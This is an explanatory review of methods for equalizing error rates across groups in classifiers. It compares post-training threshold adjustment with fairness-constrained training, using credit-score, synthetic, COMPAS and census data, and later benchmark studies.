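Suppose the weights are 1.4 for green repayers and 0.9 for blue ones, and two applicants each have a 45 percent chance of repaying. Based on the features, the first has a 30 percent chance of being a green repayer and a 15 percent chance of being a blue one. The weighted sum is 0.555, which exceeds the 0.55 chance of default, so the lender approves the loan. For the second applicant, the chances are 5 and 40 percent and the sum is 0.43, so the lender refuses. The best group-blind rule therefore treats people differently according to the color their features suggest, even though the lender never looks at anyone's color.

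This gives group-blind classifiers the kind of benchmark that Hardt and colleagues provided for group-aware ones. The best group-aware classifier is always at least as accurate as the best group-blind one, since it can ignore the group. The covariance method finds a single boundary of a chosen form, usually a straight line, and the optimal rule often doesn't have that form.

Zhang and colleagues also developed two group-blind methods, one for training and one for post-processing, and proved that both approach the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness as the data grow. Optimality can therefore be proved for training methods too, though not for the covariance constraint. This is compatible with the hardness theorem because convergence with more data does not guarantee fast computation. The earlier condition on post-processing is stricter here, since the method requires good estimates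 of both the outcome and the group.

The table compares the guarantees for the two original methods and the two-step procedure.

| | Adjustment after training | Covariance constraint during training | Two-step procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Exactly equal error rates if the totals for each group are exact | No guarantee; zero covariance allows unequal rates | Gap shrinks as data grow, however complex the model |
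| Optimality | Best fair classifier if the score is the true probability; possibly no better than a coin toss if the model outputs only labels | No guarantee; training may stop at a local solution | Close to the best fair classifier in the chosen class |
| Data needed | Output, group and outcome for past cases; output and group for new ones | Features, group and outcome for past cases; only features for new ones | Features, group and outcome for past cases; features and group for new ones |
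| Computation | A small linear program or a one-dimensional search | A series of convex problems | First step intractable for most classes of models |
| Model types | Any model that outputs a label or a score | Classifiers with a decision boundary and a convex loss | Any class of yes-or-no classifiers, in theory |

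## What the two papers' own experiments found

The two papers' experiments were the first evidence of the trade-offs in equalizing error rates. Hardt and colleagues calculated how much profit a lender would lose by adjusting its credit-score thresholds. Zafar and colleagues tested both papers' methods on artificial data and on ProPublica's COMPAS data.

### Credit scores and profit

Hardt and colleagues used data that the US Federal Reserve had assembled for a 2007 report to Congress. The credit bureau TransUnion drew the records of 301,536 anonymous people in June 2003 and updated them in December 2004, and the Federal Reserve linked them to demographic information from the Social Security Administration. Hardt and colleagues call the credit scores in this data FICO scores, but they are TransUnion's own TransRisk scores, one of three kinds that the Federal Reserve studied.

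A person counts as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account within the following 18 to 24 months. The study compares Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people.

American lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and 82 percent of people at that score did not default on any account. Hardt and colleagues therefore imagined a lender that breaks even when 82 percent of its borrowers avoid default. For such a lender, a bad loan costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a good loan earns. They calculated the most profitable thresholds under five policies:

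| Policy | Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Each group's threshold is the score at which 82% of that group do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone, at the score where 82% of all people do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same share of non-defaulters and the same share of defaulters qualify in every group | 80.2% |
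| Demographic parity | The same share of people qualifies in every group | 69.8% |

The race-blind policy loses almost no profit, but among people who would not default, Black people qualify much less often under it than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reverses this disadvantage. In every group, the thresholds for equal opportunity and the average thresholds for equalized odds lie between the race-blind and demographic parity thresholds.

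Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2 percent of its profit, and equalized odds costs it 19.8 percent. The difference arises because the scores predict default best for white people, who are also the largest group. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of non-defaulters in each group, but it can still reject a larger share of white defaulters because it can identify them better. Under equalized odds, white defaulters must also get loans as often as defaulters in the group for which the scores predict default worst. Each loan to a defaulter wipes out the earnings from 4.6 good loans. The lender limits its losses by lending less overall, so people in every group who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

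These percentages are shares of profit and are a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants would repay, and the lender approves 570 of them along with 30 defaulters, making 740 correct decisions. If it lowers the threshold and approves another 30 repayers and 10 defaulters, it makes 760 correct decisions, but its profit falls by 3.6 percent because only 75 percent of the extra borrowers repay. A policy can therefore become more accurate but less profitable, so a profit loss of 19.8 percent can't be compared with the accuracy losses that Zafar and colleagues report.

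The study is also more an illustration than an estimate for real lenders. Someone who misses payments on an old credit card counts as a defaulter even if they would have repaid the new loan. At a score of 620, the default rate under this definition was 18 percent, but the chance of default on a new loan was only about 2 percent. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition because a higher default rate shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly. They also calculated thresholds and profits from the same totals, without testing them on a separate group of people. That matters little with 300,000 records, but it means the study tested what the policies cost when the error rates are known, not how well a developer can estimate those rates.

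### Three artificial populations

Zafar and colleagues started with artificial data, where they could control how the groups differ. Each of the three data sets has 10,000 people with two numerical features. There are 2,500 people for every combination of group and true label, so half of each group has a positive true label. Because the groups' base rates are equal, the flaw in the 2017 covariance formula that appears when base rates differ cannot affect these tests.

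Zafar and colleagues trained on half of each data set, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits. All the classifiers were forms of logistic regression. The first two methods were versions of the covariance constraint, a group-blind one and a group-aware one that had the sensitive attribute as an extra feature. The third was the adjustment of Hardt and colleagues.

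The fourth is a simple baseline that Zafar and colleagues devised. It trains an ordinary classifier and finds the people misclassified in the group with the higher error rate. It then retrains with increasingly heavy penalties for mistakes about those people until the gap between the groups' error rates on the training data is small enough. Like the group-blind version, it does not use group membership to make decisions.

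The data sets differ in which error rates are unequal when nobody imposes a constraint:

| | Difference between the groups | Accuracy | FPR, groups 0 and 1 | FNR, groups 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | Positives are alike; group 0's negatives resemble positives more than group 1's do | 85% | 25%, 6% | 14%, 14% |
| Setting 2 | Group 1 is a copy of group 0, shifted upward on the second feature | 78% | 14%, 30% | 31%, 12% |
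| Setting 3 | Group 0 is harder to predict | 80% | 33%, 8% | 26%, 12% |

The next table shows the results of constraining the FPRs, the FNRs or both. Each cell lists the accuracy, the FPR gap and the FNR gap, in that order. A gap is positive when group 0 has the higher rate.

| Setting | Method | Equal FPRs only | Equal FNRs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Covariance, group-blind | 80%; 0.02, 0.00 | – | – |
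| 1 | Covariance, group-aware | 85%; 0.00, 0.25 | – | 83%; 0.07, 0.01 |
| 1 | Adjustment after training | 85%; 0.00, 0.21 | – | 80%; 0.00, 0.02 |
| 1 | Reweighting baseline | 65%; 0.00, 0.00 | – | – |
| 2 | Covariance, group-blind | 75%; −0.01, 0.01 | 75%; −0.01, 0.01 | 75%; −0.01, 0.01 |
| 2 | Covariance, group-aware | 80%; 0.00, 0.03 | 80%; 0.02, 0.01 | 80%; 0.01, 0.02 |
| 2 | Adjustment after training | 80%; 0.00, 0.03 | 80%; 0.03, 0.00 | 79%; 0.00, −0.01 |
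| 2 | Reweighting baseline | 59%; −0.01, 0.15 | 59%; −0.15, 0.01 | 76%; −0.04, 0.03 |
| 3 | Covariance, group-blind | 77%; 0.00, 0.19 | 77%; 0.55, 0.04 | 69%; −0.01, 0.06 |
| 3 | Covariance, group-aware | 78%; 0.00, 0.42 | 79%; 0.38, 0.03 | 77%; 0.14, 0.06 |
| 3 | Adjustment after training | 78%; 0.01, 0.44 | 79%; 0.41, 0.02 | 67%; 0.02, 0.00 |
| 3 | Reweighting baseline | 57%; 0.01, 0.09 | 67%; 0.44, 0.01 | 38%; −0.43, 0.01 |

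In setting 2, constraining either the false positive rate or the false negative rate has almost the same effect as constraining both, because the ordinary classifier errs in opposite directions for the two groups. Group 1 has many false positives and few false negatives, while group 0 has the reverse. Tilting the boundary so that fewer people in group 1 get a positive prediction removes some of that group's false positives and adds false negatives, which brings both of its error rates closer to group 0's.

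In setting 3, closing only one gap widens the other, because the ordinary classifier has both a higher FPR and a higher FNR for group 0. To find more of that group's positives, a classifier has to predict positive for more of its members, and many of those extra predictions are wrong. When Zafar and colleagues constrained only the FNRs, the group-blind version reduced the FNR gap from 0.14 to 0.04 but raised the FPR gap from 0.25 to 0.55. Correcting one error rate without checking the other can therefore leave the disadvantaged group worse off overall. With constraints on both rates, the group-blind version brought both gaps near zero, but its accuracy fell from 80 to 69 percent.

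The group-aware version did not close both gaps in setting 3, where it left an FPR gap of 0.14, and it fell short in the same way, but by less, in setting 1. This is probably because the covariance is an imperfect substitute that can be near zero while the error rates still differ. The baseline did much worse. With both constraints in setting 3, it classified only 38 percent of cases correctly, fewer than random guessing would.

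### The price of ignoring the group

Zafar and colleagues conclude that their group-blind classifier is only about five percentage points less accurate than the two methods that use group membership. Their table shows a gap of this size in setting 2, and the way they generated the data explains it.

In that setting, group 1 is an exact copy of group 0 shifted up three units on the second feature. A classifier that knows a person's group can undo the shift, so the two groups look the same and have the same error rates. Based on the distributions in the paper, the best such classifier should be right about 81 percent of the time, and the reported figure is 80 percent. A group-blind classifier with a straight boundary can equalize error rates only by ignoring the second feature, because any weight on that feature favors group 1. Using the first feature alone, it should be right 75 percent of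 the time, which matches the reported figure.

The fair group-aware classifier was more accurate than the ordinary classifier, which reached 78 percent, because the ordinary one did not use group membership as a feature. Part of the accuracy gap between the group-aware and group-blind fair classifiers therefore comes from this extra feature.

The five-point accuracy difference in setting 1 comes from comparing classifiers that are not equally fair. Positives have the same feature distribution in both groups, so any group-blind rule has the same FNR for both. The group-aware methods equalized the FPRs by applying a stricter rule to group 0, which created an FNR gap of 0.21 or 0.25. When the adjustment of Hardt and colleagues had to close both gaps, its accuracy fell to 80 percent, the same as the group-blind classifier's. The group-aware covariance version kept 83 percent but left an FPR gap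 of 0.07.

The difference in accuracy between the group-blind and group-aware methods varies even more in setting 3. With a constraint on only one error rate, the group-blind classifier was one or two points less accurate than the group-aware methods. With both constraints, it was eight points less accurate than the group-aware covariance version, which failed to equalize the FPRs, but two points more accurate than the adjustment. The adjustment can be less accurate than a group-blind classifier when the scores are not the true probabilities. In setting 3 the clusters of people have different shapes, so the true probabilities follow curves that a logistic regression on the two raw features cannot reproduce. The group-blind classifier also left a slightly larger FNR gap, which may explain some of its advantage over the adjustment.

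The five-point loss is therefore a fair summary of setting 2 only. The loss varies between problems because it depends on how much knowing a person's group would add to the information already in the features.

### The COMPAS test

For their test on real data, Zafar and colleagues used records of 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's file to train and test classifiers that predicted who would reoffend within two years. The features were age category, sex, race, number of prior offenses, and whether the current charge was a felony, but not the COMPAS scores. They again trained on half of the people (2,639) and tested on the other half, repeating this for five random splits.

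Without a constraint, the classifier was right 66.8 percent of the time. Its FPR was 35 percent for Black and 17 percent for white defendants, and its FNR was 31 and 61 percent. With Black defendants as group 0, the gaps were 0.18 and −0.30. The opposite signs make this a case like setting 2, so a constraint on one rate should help with the other, and it did:

| Method | Equal FPRs only | Equal FNRs only | Both |
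|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance, group-aware | 66.0%; 0.06, −0.14 | 66.2%; 0.03, −0.10 | 66.1%; 0.03, −0.11 |
| Adjustment after training | 65.9%; 0.02, −0.08 | 65.3%; −0.06, −0.01 | 64.5%; −0.01, −0.01 |
| Reweighting baseline | 64.3%; 0.03, −0.11 | 66.0%; 0.00, −0.07 | 66.0%; 0.01, −0.09 |

With both constraints, the covariance method lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy and the adjustment lost 2.3. In a test set of 2,639 people, that is about 18 extra mistakes for the covariance method and 61 for the adjustment. But the covariance method left a larger gap between the groups. White reoffenders were 11 percentage points more likely than Black reoffenders to receive a low-risk prediction, while the adjustment left a difference of one point.

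A fairer comparison in the same table uses the adjustment when it had to equalize only the FPRs. It was then right 65.9 percent of the time, with gaps of 0.02 and −0.08. Both gaps are smaller than those the covariance method left with both constraints, and the accuracy is only 0.2 points lower. Zafar and colleagues say that all the methods reach similar accuracy at a given level of fairness, and later studies compare methods at matched levels.

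The repeated-reweighting baseline failed badly on the artificial data but did well on this data set. With both constraints, it left slightly smaller gaps than the more elaborate covariance method, at nearly the same accuracy.

The table can also be used to check the credit study's result. With "reoffends" as the positive label, equal opportunity means equal FPRs. Adjustment to equalize FPRs lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and adjustment to satisfy equalized odds lowered it by 2.3. The loss from equalized odds was again more than twice the loss from equal opportunity, although the credit study measured profit rather than accuracy.

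Small differences in this table deserve little weight. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for a single test set is about 0.05 for an FPR gap and 0.06 for an FNR gap. Averaging over five splits reduces this somewhat, but the splits draw on the same people, and Zafar and colleagues don't report how much the results varied. The FNR gap of 0.11 is probably real, but the difference between FPR gaps of 0.03 and 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

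Zafar and colleagues attribute the covariance method's failure to close the gaps to the small data set, since 2,639 training cases may be too few to estimate the covariance well. The adjustment needs less data because it has only a few numbers to set. Another possible reason, which more data would not fix, is the 2017 formula's flaw with unequal base rates, which are 52 and 39 percent here. If misclassified people in both groups were equally far from the boundary, zero covariance under that formula would leave the white FNR about a third higher than the Black one. Rates of 44 and 33 percent, for example, would give the gap of −0.11 that they found. The released code apparently uses the corrected formula, so the published results do not show which explanation is right.

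Race was a feature in all of these classifiers, so they could use it when making decisions. Zafar and colleagues therefore did not test their group-blind version on real data in this paper, although group-blindness was their main reason for preferring training to adjustment. Their evidence that a classifier can have equal error rates without using group membership comes entirely from the artificial populations.

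### Flaws in the COMPAS data

The COMPAS data also have problems that limit what any experiment on them can establish. The best-known is a surplus of reoffenders, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* traces to 998 people who should not be in the two-year file. Without them, the share of reoffenders falls from 51 to 43 percent among Black defendants and from 39 to 30 percent among white defendants. The rates in Zafar and colleagues' sample almost exactly match the uncorrected ones, so the sample presumably contains the same error.

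The error hardly affects the FPR and FNR of the COMPAS scores, but it matters more for a new classifier, because training on too many reoffenders makes the classifier predict reoffending too often. The error also makes the accuracy figures look better than they are. In Zafar and colleagues' data, predicting that nobody will reoffend is right 53 percent of the time, compared with 66.8 percent for the trained classifier. With the corrected counts for Black and white defendants, the same blanket prediction would be right about 62 percent of the time. This prediction is useless, but it satisfies equalized odds perfectly, with an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 100 percent in both groups. A retrained classifier would probably become more accurate too, but it would have less room to improve on the blanket prediction.

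Other errors are smaller. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, ProPublica checked 400 cases and found that it had matched 3.75 percent of them to the wrong criminal records. It also calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of the screening date, so some defendants were up to two years younger at screening than the file indicates. Age category was one of the experiment's five features. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of fairness research data, adds that the file does not clearly show whether a defendant was in jail or free before trial, which matters because someone in jail has little opportunity to commit a new offense.

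Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that such data make a poor benchmark even without clerical errors. The two-year follow-up includes arrests after the original case closed, which a judge deciding on pretrial release is not trying to predict. The number of prior arrests, a natural feature for such a model, depends on how heavily police patrol a neighborhood. If two men each have three arrests, a classifier may treat them alike even though one has a serious record and the other merely lived where police arrest people for trivial things.

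#### Rearrest and reoffending

The most serious problem is that the outcome is rearrest, and not everyone who commits a crime gets arrested. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) points to drug offenses as the clearest case of unequal enforcement. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black Americans for it. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests a smaller difference.

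They worked out how far hidden offenses could change the error rates. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that the data record every Black reoffender but miss some white ones, and that nobody is arrested for a crime they did not commit. They then asked what would follow if both groups really reoffended at the same rate.

For 1,000 white defendants with the proportions in ProPublica's file, police did not rearrest 606, and COMPAS had labeled 142 of these higher risk, an FPR of 23 percent. If white and Black defendants actually reoffended at the same rate, about 120 of the 606 reoffended without being rearrested, leaving 486 who did not reoffend. If COMPAS had labeled all 120 low risk, all 142 would still be false positives, and the true FPR would be 142/486, or 29 percent. If it had labeled all 120 higher risk, only 22 false positives would remain, and the FPR would be about 5 percent.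 Even the higher figure is far below the 45 percent for Black defendants. The same calculation puts the white FNR between 37 and 60 percent, compared with 28 percent for Black defendants. ProPublica's finding therefore holds under this assumption, and the disparities may be larger than the reported rates suggest.

The results for fair classifiers are less secure because their remaining gaps are small. Suppose a classifier has an FPR of 25 percent and an FNR of 45 percent in both groups, measured by rearrest, and 39 percent of white defendants are rearrested. If another 3 percent of white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, their true FPR could be anywhere from 21 to 26 percent and their true FNR from 42 to 49 percent, by the formulas of Fogliato and colleagues. A classifier that looks fair could then have gaps of four points. The adjustment's one-point gaps are measured by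 rearrest, and the gaps measured by actual reoffending may be different.

#### Different training data, different predictions

Even if the labels were right, five random splits might be too few. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 classifiers on random resamples of the COMPAS training data and measured self-consistency, the probability that two such classifiers agree about the same person. If the classifiers split 51 to 50 on a defendant, self-consistency is about 0.5, and the prediction depends almost entirely on which sample the developer used.

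Nearly a quarter of the defendants in the test data were in that position, and about half had a self-consistency below 0.7. These figures are for random forests, flexible models that combine many decision trees. A logistic regression with five features probably varies less, but Cooper and colleagues show a defendant on whom 100 logistic regressions disagreed almost completely.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) then combines the classifiers into an ensemble that votes on each case and can decline to predict when the vote is too close. It reports an FPR gap on COMPAS of only 1.8 to 3 points without any fairness constraint, compared with the 18-point gap Zafar and colleagues started from. The paper also argues that choosing among a few individual models is unreliable.

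This result shows how much the starting gap depends on how researchers build the classifier. A method that reduces a gap from 18 points to 3 looks less impressive if a different ordinary method would have started at 3. But the result doesn't show that Zafar and colleagues' gap was an accident. They included race in the features, while Cooper and colleagues left the sensitive attribute out, and an ensemble that declines to classify the hardest cases avoids some of the mistakes that create a gap.

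#### What a loss of accuracy means here

Accuracy on COMPAS is measured against rearrests, so some researchers reject the idea that a fairness constraint measurably worsens predictions there. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that a constraint can correct for bias in arrests, so a classifier may match the arrest records less closely yet predict crime as well or better. On this view, some of the 61 extra mistakes counted against the adjusted classifier might be correct high-risk labels for people who reoffended without being caught.

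That is possible, but the data cannot confirm it. The constraint equalizes error rates measured against rearrest, so it relies on the same biased records as the accuracy figure. Whether it moves predictions closer to actual offending depends on which people escape arrest, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves note that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. The losses of 0.7 and 2.3 points are therefore losses of accuracy in predicting rearrest, and the loss in predicting crime could be larger, smaller or zero.

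## Independent tests on shared data sets

The two original papers tested their methods on credit scores, artificial data and records of a few thousand defendants. Other researchers have since compared the two approaches on standard public data sets. The broadest early comparison, from 2022, favored building fairness into training. A much larger study from 2023 reached the opposite conclusion for classifiers that are allowed to use group membership. It found that adjusting an accurate model after training works at least as well as every other method it tested, and that earlier comparisons had put this approach at a disadvantage.

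### An early test of both methods

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) studied how equalizing error rates affects a score's calibration. They redefined the error rates to apply to scores without a threshold. The generalized false positive rate is the average score of people who are truly negative, and the generalized false negative rate is the average of one minus the score among people who are truly positive. A defendant with a score of 0.4 who does not reoffend therefore counts as 0.4 of a false positive.

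The tests used three data sets. Adult consists of records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000; the tests compared women with men. A heart data set covers 906 adults, divided for the tests into middle-aged people and seniors. The third was ProPublica's recidivism data, with Black and white defendants. The income results are averaged over a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine, and the heart results over a random forest and a support vector machine.

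Pleiss and colleagues found that Hardt and colleagues' adjustment roughly equalized both error rates between groups on all three data sets, but the adjusted scores were no longer calibrated. They tested Zafar and colleagues' training constraint only on the recidivism data, with the same result. They plotted the error rates but did not report accuracy or running times.

The two methods also used different models. The adjustment changed the original COMPAS scores, while the training constraint produced a new logistic regression. Any difference in the results could therefore come from the models instead of the fairness methods. The test showed that both methods can equalize error rates on real data, but not which method is better.

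Pleiss and colleagues also devised an adjustment that keeps scores calibrated and equalizes only one error rate, or one weighted sum of the two. In the group with the lower rate, it replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. Suppose the two groups' rates are 0.30 and 0.20, and the second group's rate would be 0.40 if all its scores were replaced. Replacing half of them then raises its rate to 0.30.

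On the income data, this equalized the FNRs of women and men but widened the gap between their FPRs. It changed little on the heart data, because the two age groups already had nearly the same weighted error. It was impossible on the recidivism data, because the generalized FPR for Black defendants was higher than any calibrated score could produce for white defendants. The maximum for white defendants was their base rate, about 39 percent, which results from giving every one of them that rate as a score.

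### Thirteen methods on three data sets

Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, compared 18 versions of 13 fairness methods, including those of Hardt et al. and Zafar et al. They used the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data sets, the last of which covers 1,000 bank customers. The sensitive attribute was sex in Adult and German credit, and race in COMPAS. They trained on 70 percent of each data set and tested on the rest.

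This design was fairer than the 2017 test in one respect, because all the adjustment methods worked on a logistic regression, the same kind of model that Zafar and colleagues constrain. The constrained version used their released code and did not have the sensitive attribute as a feature, so the comparison tested the group-blind classifier on real data, which the 2017 paper had not done.

Methods that adjust a finished model were on average 2 to 5 percent less accurate than methods that pursued the same kind of fairness by changing the data or the training. This difference appeared on the Adult data set, where an ordinary logistic regression already has fairly similar error rates for women and men, though very different rates of positive predictions. Training methods that aimed for equal error rates therefore had little to correct and lost little accuracy, while the adjustment method of Hardt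 et al. lost more.

Islam and colleagues attribute this to the adjustment happening late, when a person's other features are no longer available. That explanation is incomplete, because Hardt and colleagues proved that the other features are unnecessary if the score is the true probability. Islam and colleagues describe their version of the adjustment as using only the yes-or-no label and the group. Because it discarded the score, it did not meet the conditions for the proof.

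The study's 2 to 5 percent figure is also hard to interpret because it averages three adjustment methods, one of which aims for demographic parity. In addition, each method ran with its recommended settings, so the classifiers still had gaps of different sizes after adjustment. A method that closes less of the gap can be expected to keep more accuracy.

The adjustment did better in the study's other tests:

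- **Running time.** On samples of 100 to 31,000 people from Adult, adjustment methods were generally among the fastest, and extra features did not slow them down. Training methods usually took longer, especially with more people.
- **Choice of model.** On Adult, the adjusted classifiers' accuracy and fairness varied only slightly across five kinds of base model.
- **Errors in the data.** Islam and colleagues corrupted the COMPAS training data for half of the Black defendants and a tenth of the others. Swapping people's ages with their numbers of prior convictions hardly affected the fairness of adjusted classifiers.

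A harder version of the error test removed some entries for race and recidivism and filled them in with standard software. In this test, classifiers adjusted after training lost 2 to 5 percent of their accuracy and 5 to 10 percent on their target fairness measure. Most methods that change the data or the training process lost 5 to 10 percent of their accuracy when the data contained errors. Those designed to equalize error rates also lost 8 to 20 percent on their fairness measure, presumably because they depend on correct predictions during training.

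Islam and colleagues also counted how many people would get a different decision if only their sensitive attribute changed. Adjusted classifiers generally did worse on this measure, as expected, because the adjustment treats the groups differently by design. The constrained classifier automatically got a perfect result because it did not take the attribute as an input. Islam and colleagues consider the measure too rigid because a classifier that does not use the attribute can still treat similar people very differently.

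### Different models before any constraint

Günlük and Lawless (2021), in *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification*, compared the methods of Hardt et al. and Zafar et al. with one of their own. They used Adult, the COMPAS data and a credit-default data set of 30,000 people, and averaged the results over ten splits of each. The Hardt and Zafar classifiers were both logistic regressions trained on the same converted features, including the sensitive attribute.

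The results from before any fairness criterion was imposed are the most revealing. Here, "gap" means the larger of the false positive rate (FPR) gap and the false negative rate (FNR) gap, in percentage points.

| Data set | Model for the training constraint: accuracy, gap | Model for the adjustment: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.2%, 11.9 | 83.0%, 18.2 |
| COMPAS | 64.6%, 47.6 | 65.9%, 27.0 |
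| Credit default | 81.2%, 4.2 | 77.9%, 0 |

Two logistic regressions trained on the same data should be nearly identical. On Adult, however, the baseline model for the training-constraint method was 2.2 points more accurate than the other baseline and had a smaller gap. On COMPAS, it was less accurate and had a gap 20 points larger. On the credit data, the other baseline had a gap of exactly zero, which suggests that it gave everyone the same prediction, leaving nothing to adjust. Differences between the fair versions therefore partly reflect differences between the baselines.

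Günlük and Lawless compared the methods at many levels of fairness by trying 30 limits on the covariance and 100 thresholds for each group. Their own method beat both competitors on two of the three data sets, and on all three when the permitted gap was below 2.5 points.

Their method learns short lists of rules, which makes it easy to see what the fairness constraint does. In one example from the COMPAS data, the unconstrained rules were right 67.2 percent of the time, with gaps of 20 and 22 points. A constraint reduced the gaps to 1 and 3.4 points and the accuracy to 65.1 percent. The new rules predict reoffending for a white defendant who is under 45 and has a high COMPAS rating. A Black defendant must also be male and charged with a misdemeanor, so the rules never flag a Black woman and their FNR for Black women is 100 percent. A classifier trained under a constraint can therefore apply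 different rules to different races as explicitly as one with separate thresholds.

### Comparing at the same level of fairness

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two common errors had distorted comparisons of this kind. Researchers compared methods that left different gaps between groups, or that started from different base models. Hardt also co-wrote the 2016 paper, so the study is not fully independent of the method it defends, but its code and detailed results are public and its argument is easy to check.

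The problem with unequal gaps arises because training methods rarely achieve exactly equal error rates, whereas researchers usually apply the adjustment in its exact form. The example from earlier in which group 0 has an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.80, and group 1 has 0.30 and 0.70, shows how much this matters. If the FPRs and TPRs may each differ by a limited amount, the most accurate adjustments are these:

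| Largest gap allowed | Group 0: FPR, TPR | Accuracy, group 0 | Accuracy, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30, 0.70 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.25, 0.75 | 75% | 72.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.20, 0.80 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 0.10, 0.80 | 85% | 77.5% |

Group 1 is unchanged in every row. A rival method that leaves gaps of five points could be 2.5 points more accurate than the exact adjustment without being any better at the task. Islam and colleagues found a penalty of about that size. In the COMPAS test by Zafar and colleagues, their constraint was likewise more accurate than the adjustment but left a larger FNR gap.

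Cruz and Hardt therefore worked out how to adjust a score to any chosen gap r. The exact method looks for one point in the ROC plot that every group can reach. The approximate method gives each group a its own point (FPRₐ, TPRₐ) and keeps the points close together. It minimizes the same expected cost as the exact method, except that the FPR and TPR are now weighted averages over the groups:

FPR = Σ P(A = a | Y = 0) · FPRₐ

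TPR = Σ P(A = a | Y = 1) · TPRₐ

The solution must satisfy two conditions. Each group's point must lie in the convex hull of its own ROC curve, and for every pair of groups a and b,

|FPRₐ − FPR_b| ≤ r and |TPRₐ − TPR_b| ≤ r

A hull calculated from data has straight edges, so the first condition is a list of linear inequalities and the whole problem is a linear program. Setting r to zero recovers the exact method. With four groups, there are eight numbers to find. Cruz and Hardt released a software package that solves the program, usually in a few seconds.

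A small r can also remove most or all of the coin tosses. In the example that Cruz and Hardt plot, exact equality moves the better-predicted groups to points inside their hulls, which they can reach only with some random decisions. With r = 0.05, every group's point is back on the edge of its hull, and the best solution needs no randomization. A developer who can tolerate a gap of five percentage points may therefore avoid randomization, the feature of the method that people find hardest to accept.

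### Unprocessing

Even when the gaps are matched, a comparison is misleading if one method starts from a better model. Researchers cannot always give every method the same base model, because many methods learn the scores and enforce fairness in the same training process. Cruz and Hardt solve this by recovering an unconstrained model from each fair one. They keep the fair model's scores and choose a new threshold for each group solely to minimize errors. They call this unprocessing because it roughly reverses the adjustment of Hardt and colleagues.

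Suppose the lender with 30 applicants has a classifier that lends to blue applicants with scores of at least 3 and green applicants with scores of at least 2. It satisfies equal opportunity and makes 22 correct decisions. To unprocess it, the lender ignores fairness and finds the threshold that gives the most correct decisions in each group. For blue applicants this is still 3, with 12 correct decisions out of 15. For green applicants, raising the threshold from 2 to 3 increases the number of correct decisions from 10 to 11. The unprocessed classifier therefore makes 23 correct decisions.

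That 23 is the number to compare with the results of other unconstrained models. If another model gets 25 right without a constraint, its scores are probably better, and the lender can adjust them until the gap is the same as in the fair classifier. If the adjusted model is then more accurate than the fair classifier, the fair training method had no advantage.

Unprocessing should hardly change a model that was trained without a constraint. Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated within each group. Cruz and Hardt prove that for such scores the threshold with the lowest expected cost is the same in every group:

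t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

As before, c_FP and c_FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. If they are equal, the threshold is 0.5 for everyone. Their plots confirm that ordinary models barely move.

Unprocessing greatly changed the results of models trained under a fairness constraint. On the largest income data set, it gave them about the same accuracy and gap as ordinary models. Adjusting the ordinary models gave them the accuracy and gap that the constrained models had before unprocessing. Apparently, changing the thresholds could undo most of what the constraint had done to the scores. If that holds generally, a developer can train the best available model first and decide afterwards how much inequality to permit.

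### Eleven thousand models

The main experiment tested whether the adjusted model is at least as accurate as its rivals at every level of fairness. Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks based on the 2018 American Community Survey, each covering 0.6 to 2.3 million people. They compared four racial groups (white, Black, Asian and other), then repeated each task with only white and Black people. A sixth data set, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, covers 49,075 people in three groups and was used to predict who will use medical services at least ten times in a year. Together these make 11 settings.

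They deliberately left out the two most popular small data sets. They rejected the COMPAS file because of its errors and biased measurements. The German credit file has only 1,000 people, its data are from 1973 to 1975, and its coding makes it impossible to recover a person's sex. This last problem also undermines the German credit results of Islam and colleagues, who compared women with men.

Cruz and Hardt combined four kinds of ordinary model with five fairness methods. The models were gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. Two of the fairness methods, learned fair representations and the correlation remover, change the data before training. The other three, exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM, work during training. Including the ordinary models used alone, there were 20 combinations. They trained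 each combination 50 times with randomly chosen hyperparameters, producing 1,000 models per test setting and 11,000 in total.

In each setting they proceeded as follows:

1. Train the 1,000 models on 60 percent of the data.
2. Unprocess all of them on another 20 percent, and select the one with the highest accuracy, whatever its gap.
3. Adjust this single model to every permitted gap, in steps of 0.01, from zero up to the gap it had without a constraint.
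4. Compare the adjusted versions with all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20 percent.

The adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of inequality in all 11 settings, where "matched" means that any difference was within the 95 percent margin of error. The comparison was generous to the other models, because each combination could use the best of 50 attempts at each level of inequality, while the adjustment had to use one model throughout.

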